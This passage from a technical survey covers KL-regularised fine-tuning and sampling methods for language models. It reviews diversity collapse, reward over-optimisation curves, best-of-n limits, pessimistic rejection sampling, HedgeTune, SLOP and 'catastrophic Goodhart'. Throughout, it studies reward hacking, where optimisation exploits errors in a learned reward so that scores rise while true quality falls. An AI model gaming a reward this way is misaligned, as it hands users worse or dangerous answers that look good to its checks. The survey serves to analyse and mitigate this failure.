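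Many experiments also blur the distinction by accident. GRPO usually penalises each token by u − log u − 1, where u is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the current model. This is an unbiased estimate of the reverse KL for that token. As Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, show, its gradient is (1 − u)∇ log π. The average of ∇ log π over the model's own samples is zero, which leaves

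−E_π[ u ∇ log π ] = −Σ π_ref ∇ log π = ∇ KL(π_ref || π)

where the sum runs over possible next tokens. The usual "reverse-KL" penalty therefore pushes each token's probabilities in the direction of a forward-KL penalty. It also ignores how an early token changes the text that follows, and so the drift of later tokens. An experiment that calls its baseline reverse KL may be testing something else.

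### Experiments with different divergences

In the Lean experiment, Kruszewski and colleagues varied the divergence used to fit the filtered model and found a trade-off between accuracy and variety. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, instead combined policy-gradient training with a second loss. They sampled eight responses to each prompt from the reference model and, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, classed a prompt as nearly solved if at least six were correct. They trained the model on the other prompts with a clipped policy gradient and no KL penalty. On the nearly solved prompts, they trained it only to stay close to the reference model's correct responses, using forward KL or the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

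They describe this second loss as a divergence from the reference model. But they keep only correct responses, so the forward-KL version amounts to fine-tuning on those responses, which trains the policy to match the filtered model on those prompts.

The table shows results after training on database queries. Bird tests the same kind of query as the training data, and Spider covers other databases. "Greedy" is the accuracy when the model always takes the most likely token. The last column averages pass@k over six mathematics tests, with k between 8 and 64. DAPO is a variant of GRPO.

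| | Bird, greedy | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, greedy | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4% | 75.0% | 71.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 58.5% | 67.7% | 73.0% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| DAPO | 60.0% | 69.0% | 71.1% | 76.7% | 52.6% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 71.0% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| Forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 77.4% | 85.7% | 61.0% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8% | 72.4% | 76.0% | 84.1% | 60.2% |

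On Bird, forward and reverse KL had nearly the same pass@16, and both were below the untrained model. On the other tasks, forward KL did much better than reverse KL, which was no better than GRPO on Spider and worse than GRPO in mathematics. These results are good evidence that training on old correct answers prevents forgetting, but weaker evidence that the direction of the KL matters, because the forward-KL method also splits the prompts and reuses stored responses.

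Applying the Jensen–Shannon loss to every prompt raised pass@16 on Bird to 76.6%, above the untrained model's score. The added variety again came with lower single-answer accuracy, as greedy accuracy fell to 57.4%, below GRPO's.

Diversity collapse also depends on the model. Training on mathematics with GRPO lowered Llama's average pass@k from 55.1% to 51.8% but raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's from 65.4% to 67.7%. Training with forward KL gave 54.4% for Llama and 70.4% for Qwen.

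Yao and colleagues obtained better results from reverse KL. Their method, FRPO (future-KL regularised policy optimisation), penalises each token for the drift that occurs between that token and the end of the response, which the usual GRPO penalty leaves out. The table shows their pass@16 scores, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
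| Before training | 36.2% | 47.5% | 55.6% |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 49.5% | 59.1% | 64.6% |
| GRPO, usual KL penalty | 50.9% | 68.3% | 61.8% |
| FRPO | 52.2% | 66.6% | 72.6% |

Every method raised pass@16 well above the base model's. FRPO had a large lead on the biggest model, where it also kept entropy higher than the other penalties did. Its lead was not large on the 4B model. In the Lean experiment, GRPO without a KL penalty fell behind its reference model only beyond about 16 tries, so 16 tries may be too few to reveal lost variety.

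Yao and colleagues also compared forward and reverse KL penalties within FRPO on the smallest model. Reverse KL had a higher pass@16 on five of six benchmarks, including MATH500, where it scored 84.8% to forward KL's 75.6%. On the competition problems of AIME 2025, it scored 11.8% to forward KL's 18.9%. They suggest that forward KL keeps entropy higher than is useful for mathematics. When they subtracted a baseline from both penalties, reverse KL led on only four benchmarks, and forward KL led by seven points on MATH500. The details of the estimator therefore seem to matter about as much as the direction of the KL. Because the ablation only compares penalties, it isn't evidence against fitting a target distribution by minimizing forward KL.

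### DMPO and the difference between quality and variety

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) add a distribution-matching loss to GRPO in *Beyond Mode Collapse*. Their method, DMPO (distribution-matching policy optimisation), gives each response in a group a desired share proportional to exp(r/T), where T is a temperature. It calculates the model's share for each response from the average log probability per token, then minimises the squared difference between the two shares. They describe this loss as an approximation to forward KL, which they avoid using directly because its gradients can become very large.

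DMPO was tested on hard optimisation problems, such as finding a short route through many cities, because these have many valid solutions of different quality. When the problems were given as images, DMPO's solutions averaged 43.1% of the quality of those from a strong conventional solver, compared with 38.4% for GRPO and 38.9% for FlowRL. On text problems, DMPO scored 43.9% and GRPO 40.1%. In mathematics, average accuracy was 44.5% for DMPO, 42.5% for GRPO and 40.2% for FlowRL.

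These numbers measure how good the solutions are, not how much they differ, so a model could score well by repeating one excellent route. DMPO's entropy was lower than GRPO's, which Li, Li and colleagues interpret as "structured diversity". A direct count of distinct good solutions would be better evidence of variety. The matching loss alone reached 38.5% on the image problems, about the same as GRPO, so the improvement came from combining the two losses.

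DMPO's implied target is also much narrower than its formula suggests, because DMPO averages over tokens. For two 400-token responses with T = 1, a reward gap of 0.1 implies a log-probability gap of 0.1 nats per token, or 40 nats in total, so the target makes the better response about 2 × 10^17 times as likely. The target gives equally rewarded responses equal probabilities per token, so DMPO can raise the probability of a rare correct answer, as MARA does. But even a small difference in reward strongly concentrates probability on the better response.

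### Is variety worth preserving?

Researchers also disagree about whether a model should match the reference model's variety. Korbak and colleagues consider collapse a fault even when the reward is perfect, because they see a language model as describing a range of plausible text. Other alignment researchers reply that a system should usually give the answer that looks best given the available information. On this view, the KL penalty is a practical safeguard that keeps the model exploring during training and slows its changes so that the reward model stays accurate. A developer who wants ten different answers should reward variety across the set, since there is no particular reason to want the proportions found in web text.

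Defenders of the target distribution reply that those proportions contain information. Human text reflects knowledge and values that a reward model captures only in part, so it makes sense to treat the reference model as a prior and the reward as limited evidence. If a model's purpose is to predict, a conditioned version of the original distribution is also the correct target rather than a compromise. This argument is strongest when the reward is unreliable, but it gives less reason to preserve every correct proof in its original proportion.

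The right amount of variety depends on the use. Suppose a model has two approaches to a problem, with a 60% chance that the first is the one that works and a 40% chance that the second is. With one try, always using the first succeeds 60% of the time, while choosing in proportion to these chances succeeds only 52% of the time. With ten independent tries and a checker, always using the first still succeeds 60% of the time, but choosing in proportion succeeds 99.8% of the time. The best probability of choosing the first approach is 100% with one try, 60% with two and about 51% with ten. If the model has a record of its failed tries, it needs no randomness, because it can try the second approach after the first fails.

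Training for pass@k rewards a model for solving a problem at least once in a fixed number of tries, k. In the Lean experiment, GRPO trained this way solved more problems within 256 tries than ordinary GRPO did, but its single-try accuracy barely improved on the reference model's.

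## What happens when the reward is wrong?

A learned reward model makes mistakes, so selecting for high scores also selects for responses whose scores are too high. Suppose that 999 in 1,000 of the reference model's responses have true quality spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the reward model scores them correctly. The remaining one in 1,000 has a quality of 0, but the reward model scores it 2. Best-of-n returns this bad response whenever it is among the n draws, which has probability 1 − 0.999^n.

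| n | Bad response returned | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 31 | 3.1% | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.09 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.63 | 0.37 |

The average score keeps rising as n grows, but true quality peaks at n = 31 and is below the reference model's by n = 1,000. This is called reward over-optimisation. Ordinary testing can easily miss the fault, because 100 random responses have a 90% chance of not including the bad one.

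### Measured over-optimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured the effect in 2022 with a large "gold" reward model standing in for people. It had 6 billion parameters and labelled pairs of responses, which they used to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and scored the results with the gold one. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, these formulas fit the gain in gold score:

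best-of-n: d (a − b d)

PPO: d (a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL. The PPO curve returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL of its peak. If best-of-n peaks at n = 64, then by the formula it falls back to the reference model's level at n of about 900,000. Setting n moderately too high therefore loses some of the gain but rarely all of it, unless the reward model has a fault as severe as the one in the example.

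Larger reward models had a smaller b, so optimisation did less damage. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but peaked at almost the same KL. Adding a KL penalty to PPO did not improve the gold score at a given KL, so it worked like stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings. When they compared best-of-n and PPO at the same learned reward instead of the same KL, the two looked much more alike, and PPO reached a higher peak gold score.

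Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Random noise in the scores doesn't explain the decline. If quality and error were independent and normally distributed, the gold score would keep rising as a fixed fraction of the learned score (half of it if the two had equal variance). Their experiment can't measure the further errors that arise when human raters misjudge a response, because it treats the gold model's scores as the truth.

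*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar curves for DPO and related methods, and fitted the PPO formula to them. When GPT-4 judged quality, the formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL. Correcting for response length did not remove the over-optimisation.

Aouad and colleagues asked how the peak depends on the number of comparisons, M, used to train the reward model. In their theoretical model, rewards are normal with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all responses is relevant to any one prompt. The limit of σ√(2K) on the gain from moving K nats then becomes

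σ √( 2 min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, this bound stops rising at 6.4 nats, and doubling the data adds only about 0.7 nats. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the peak scores followed the square root of log M. But for the smallest reward model, log M fitted almost as well (R² of 0.990 instead of 0.992), so the evidence against faster growth, such as the square root of M (0.803), is much stronger than the evidence for the square root of log M specifically. The fit covered only the height of the peak, not the decline after it, and no language models were trained against the rewards.

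### A limit on every selection method

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analysed how much true reward a method can lose to an imperfect reward model. They compare it with any better policy π*, whose coverage coefficient is

C = E_π*[ π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

A low C means the reference model often gives the responses that π* favours. If π* is the filtered model and the reference model is correct with probability A, then C = 1/A. The reward model's error, ε², is the average squared difference between its scores and the true rewards on the reference model's responses.

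For any selection method and any achievable coverage level of at least 16, they prove that there are rewards for which the method falls short of some such π* by at least

¼ √( C ε² )

A reward model with an average squared error of ε² on the reference model's output can still be wrong by ε√C on every response in a group that makes up 1/C of that output. If the scores are the only evidence, drawing more samples won't show whether the group is as good as it looks. This is the worst case, so a particular reward model may do less harm.

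Best-of-n has an additional problem. It can make a response up to n times as likely as before, so the average squared error on the responses it returns can be as high as nε². Huang and colleagues prove that, for rewards between 0 and 1 and ignoring constants and logarithms, its shortfall is at most

C/n + √( n ε² )

As n grows, the first term falls because best-of-n is more likely to find a good response, while the second rises because it is also more likely to find one with an inflated score. The two balance when n is about (C/ε)^(2/3), which gives a shortfall of about (Cε²)^(1/3). With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the best n is about 100 and the shortfall is about 0.1, compared with about 0.03 for the best possible method. Huang and colleagues also prove that in some cases best-of-n can't do better than this slower rate in ε, even with the best n.

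The gap disappears if no response is much more than C times as likely under π* as under the reference model. The filtered model meets this condition exactly, so a well-tuned best-of-n is nearly optimal when responses are either right or wrong, even if the reward model gives them graded scores.

### Pessimistic rejection sampling

Huang and colleagues propose a sampler that separates the amount of computation from the strength of optimisation. It aims at the distribution

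π_ref(y|x) max( 0, (r(x, y) − λ)/γ )

where γ sets the strength of the penalty and λ makes the probabilities add up to one. This distribution maximises the average learned reward minus γ times (C − 1)/2, where C is now the model's own coverage coefficient. The penalty is a χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which rises much faster than KL when a model makes rare responses common. A response's weight grows in proportion to its score, whereas in the KL-regularised target it grows exponentially.

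The sampler first draws a batch of responses and finds the λ for which their average weight is one. It then does rejection sampling with these weights. Once there are enough draws, adding more only brings the output closer to a fixed distribution, so it doesn't optimize the reward any harder. With the best γ, about ε/√C, the shortfall matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. In the example with C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the sampler needs about 320 draws, compared with 100 for best-of-n. The developer still has to choose γ without knowing C or ε.

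Huang and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, with 20,000 stored responses per prompt. With OASST, a weak reward model, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell as n increased, while the pessimistic sampler's accuracy kept rising. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the reference model, Phi-3-Mini, for four reward models.

| | OASST (1.4B) | Gemma-RM (2B) | Llama-RM (3B) | ArmoRM (7B) |
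|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8,192 | −5.6 ± 1.1 | 4.1 ± 1.1 | 12.1 ± 1.0 | 13.1 ± 1.0 |
| Pessimistic sampler | 0.9 ± 0.9 | 5.6 ± 0.9 | 12.0 ± 0.9 | 12.4 ± 0.9 |

The sampler prevented the loss of accuracy with the weakest reward model, but had no clear advantage with the two strongest. The comparison also favours the sampler, because Huang and colleagues chose the best γ for each case but fixed n at 8,192. A smaller n would have avoided much of the damage with OASST, since best-of-n's accuracy rose before it fell as n grew. They note that answers here are either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that well-tuned best-of-n does nearly as well as the sampler in that case.

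### Does win rate change the verdict?

One of the same researchers later co-wrote a partial defence of best-of-n, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026). Sriraman and Block judge a method by its win rate against the reference model instead of its average true reward. They also measure the reward model's error differently, as the probability η that it ranks a random pair of responses wrongly, with mistakes about ties counting as half. Like Gui and colleagues, they argue that rewards learned from comparisons may have no meaningful scale.

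They prove that best-of-n's shortfall in win rate is at most about

n η + (the share of π* that requires more than an n-fold increase in probability)

ignoring constants and logarithms. No method that relies on the same samples and scores can guarantee a better result than best-of-n with the right n, apart from a logarithmic factor. Too large an n still does harm, because the first term keeps growing.

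To remove this danger, Sriraman and Block draw N responses and return a random one from the top 1/M by score. As N grows, the output approaches the reference model restricted to its top 1/M of responses, so no response becomes more than M times as likely as it was under the reference model. In the opening example, M = 22 returns the bad response 2.2% of the time and gives an average quality of 0.956, slightly above best-of-n's peak of 0.939. Drawing more responses doesn't lower this average. M still needs tuning, and the paper offers proofs rather than experiments. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-n to remain more common where developers don't need this protection.

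The two results differ because average reward depends on how good or bad a response is, while win rate depends only on which response is better. The proofs against best-of-n use rare responses whose scores have large errors. Suppose one response in 1,000 has a true reward of 100 and all the others have rewards below 1. A method that always returns the best of the others gets over 99 points less reward than one that finds the rare response, but its win rate is only about 0.1 percentage points lower. Sriraman and Block also prove that the pessimistic sampler can do much worse than their method on win rate.

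Both results are correct, and the choice between them depends on the use. Win rate works for comparing two summaries but measures safety poorly, because an answer that recommends a fatal dose of medicine counts as one lost comparison, the same as an answer that loses for slightly clumsy wording. If 1% of answers become dangerous, the win rate falls by at most one percentage point.

### Tuning with a few true rewards

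If a developer can get true rewards for some responses, they can measure the peak instead of relying on a worst-case bound. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call this "hedging". Their algorithm, HedgeTune, converts the learned scores to quantiles u between 0 and 1 and estimates the average true quality q(u) at each quantile. For best-of-n, it then finds the n that solves

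∫₀¹ q(u) (1 + n log u) u^(n−1) du = 0

The left side is proportional to the rate at which average true quality changes with n. For soft best-of-n, which picks a response at random but favours higher scores, the equivalent condition is that true quality and the learned quantile are uncorrelated among the responses it returns. At that point, favouring higher scores slightly more does not raise average true quality.

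In best-of-n, true quality can change direction more than once as n grows, although Khalaf and colleagues state that it has at most one turning point. Suppose true quality is 1 for responses between the 90th and 99.9th percentiles of the learned score and for those above the 99.999th, and 0 for all others. Average quality is then 0.91 for best-of-100, 0.10 for best-of-10,000, and almost 1 for best-of-1,000,000. A single peak is guaranteed if true quality rises and then falls as the learned score increases. Otherwise, a developer should check the whole curve of average quality against n, because the equation for the turning point can have several solutions.

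A synthetic test used 60,000 responses to one prompt and reversed the relation between learned and true reward for the top 5% of scores. Once n reached about 50, soft best-of-n with the tuned setting had about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. Other experiments trained small reward models on labels from a larger one, with 25% of the labels wrong in some runs. Tuning found a setting near the peak when true reward rose and then fell, but the unmodified reference model was the best choice when the learned reward was misleading from the start.

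*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) extends this idea to several models. Its method, the sharpened logarithmic opinion pool (SLOP), multiplies the probabilities that different language models give a response, each raised to its own power, and treats the exponential of a reward as another such factor. The method fits these powers, or weights, by gradient ascent on a small set of examples with known true rewards. A negative weight raises the probability of responses that the corresponding model scores low. To sample approximately from the pool, SLOP draws responses from one of the models and chooses among them using the weighted scores.

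One experiment used multiple-choice science questions with a synthetic reward that favoured a wrong answer at a chosen rate. The reference model was right 63.4% of the time, and following the reward alone was only as accurate as the reward itself. With weights fitted on 200 examples, SLOP mostly matched or beat both. When the reward was right less than about 40% of the time, SLOP gave it a negative weight, which favoured the answers it scored low. A version close to HedgeTune, which can't use negative weights, ignored the reward in this range. The reward's errors did not depend on how hard the sampler optimised, and each question had at most five possible answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about rare faults that appear only at large n.

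The second experiment pooled four language models on GSM8K and used no separate reward model. The table gives accuracy averaged over runs with 20 to 200 draws. The SLOP column uses the version that always returns the highest-scoring response, and the best-of-n column uses whichever of several scores performed best.

| Model that draws the responses | One draw | Best-of-n | SLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
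| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 84.3% |

SLOP scored one to three points higher than best-of-n with the three weaker models, but no higher with the strongest, Phi-3.5-mini. A single response from Phi-3.5-mini was more accurate than any pool that drew its responses from a weaker model, so a developer with all four models would do better to start with Phi-3.5-mini.

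### When a KL penalty gives no protection

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask whether staying close to the reference model is enough to protect true quality. They write the learned reward as true quality plus an error. The answer depends on how quickly very large rewards become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if, for every positive s, the probability of a reward above t exceeds exp(−st) once t is large enough. A distribution that gives rewards above t a probability of 1/t² is heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are not.

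Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reference model's rewards are heavy-tailed, another model can have an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence from the reference model arbitrarily close to zero. It only has to give responses with extreme rewards slightly more often. For example, suppose the reference model's probability of a reward above t is 1/t². Raising the probability of a reward above 10,000 from one in 100 million to one in 1,000 adds at least 10 to the average reward, but the KL divergence is only about 0.01 nats. The other 99.9% of responses hardly change, so if the extreme scores come from errors, true quality stays about the same. The paper calls this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

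Selecting responses by a reward threshold has the same weakness. Suppose the reward's error is independent of true quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail. As the threshold rises, the average true quality of the selected responses returns to the reference model's average, because almost all of them passed the threshold due to error. Sriraman and Block's method also selects by a threshold, so it avoids this only if M stays moderate.

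The opposite happens when errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. If true quality is also light-tailed and has no upper limit, it rises without limit as β approaches zero. The independence assumption is important because light tails alone are not enough, as Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall with ordinary reward models.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Scores for 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores from the larger reward model. Producing the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. This is reasonable evidence that these reward models did not have heavy tails, but some faults could be too rare to appear in 16,000 samples,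 and the search might have missed them. Even with heavy tails, training might not find the harmful low-KL models, since the proof shows only that they exist.

### Reaching the target exactly can make things worse

The heavy-tail result has a stronger consequence for methods that aim at the KL-regularised target, because heavy-tailed rewards make Z, the average of exp(r/β), infinite for every β. The target then does not exist, and J has no maximum. Rejection sampling needs a maximum reward, which heavy-tailed rewards do not have. Soft best-of-n does not converge as n grows, because a larger batch can contain a more extreme score that takes most of the weight.

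Real language models have a limited response length, so Z is finite and the target exists. But a few extreme scores can still dominate it. A faulty response with probability p under the reference model takes more than half of the target's probability if its score exceeds

β log Z₀ + β log(1/p)

where Z₀ is the contribution of all other responses to Z. For p = one in a million and β = 0.1, the second term is only 1.4.

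The opening example shows how much the choice of target matters. The table compares four methods, each set so that the other responses it returns average about 0.85 in quality.

| | Bad response returned |
|---|---|
| Random choice from the top 30% | 0.3% |
| Best-of-6 | 0.6% |
| Pessimistic sampler, γ = 0.1 | 1.4% |
| KL-regularised target, β = 0.15 | 84% |

If the bad response had a score of 1.1 instead of 2, the KL-regularised target would return it only 1.3% of the time. Best-of-6 would return it as often as before, because best-of-n uses only how the scores rank.

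Any method that reaches the KL-regularised target exactly would return the bad response 84% of the time, whether it uses PPO, rejection sampling, distribution matching or trajectory balance. Better optimisation can't correct the reward, and a poor approximation of the target may be safer. For example, soft best-of-n with six draws can't return the bad response more than 0.6% of the time, but with 10,000 draws it would come close to 84%. Huang and colleagues add that in some cases no choice of β lets the exact KL-regularised target match the guarantee of their pessimistic sampler.

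Bounding the reward, or replacing it with a quantile as QRPO does, prevents a model from earning arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference model, but it doesn't correct errors in how the reward ranks responses. With a yes/no checker, the filtered model still produces the wrong responses that the checker accepts. Suppose 1% of the reference model's responses are correct, and the checker accepts all of those plus wrong responses that make up another 0.5%. A third of the filtered model's responses are then wrong. On a harder prompt, where only 0.1% are correct and the checker still accepts the same 0.5% that are wrong, five in six are wrong. Drawing more samples or matching the filtered model more closely can't lower these shares, so the developer needs a better checker or a different target.
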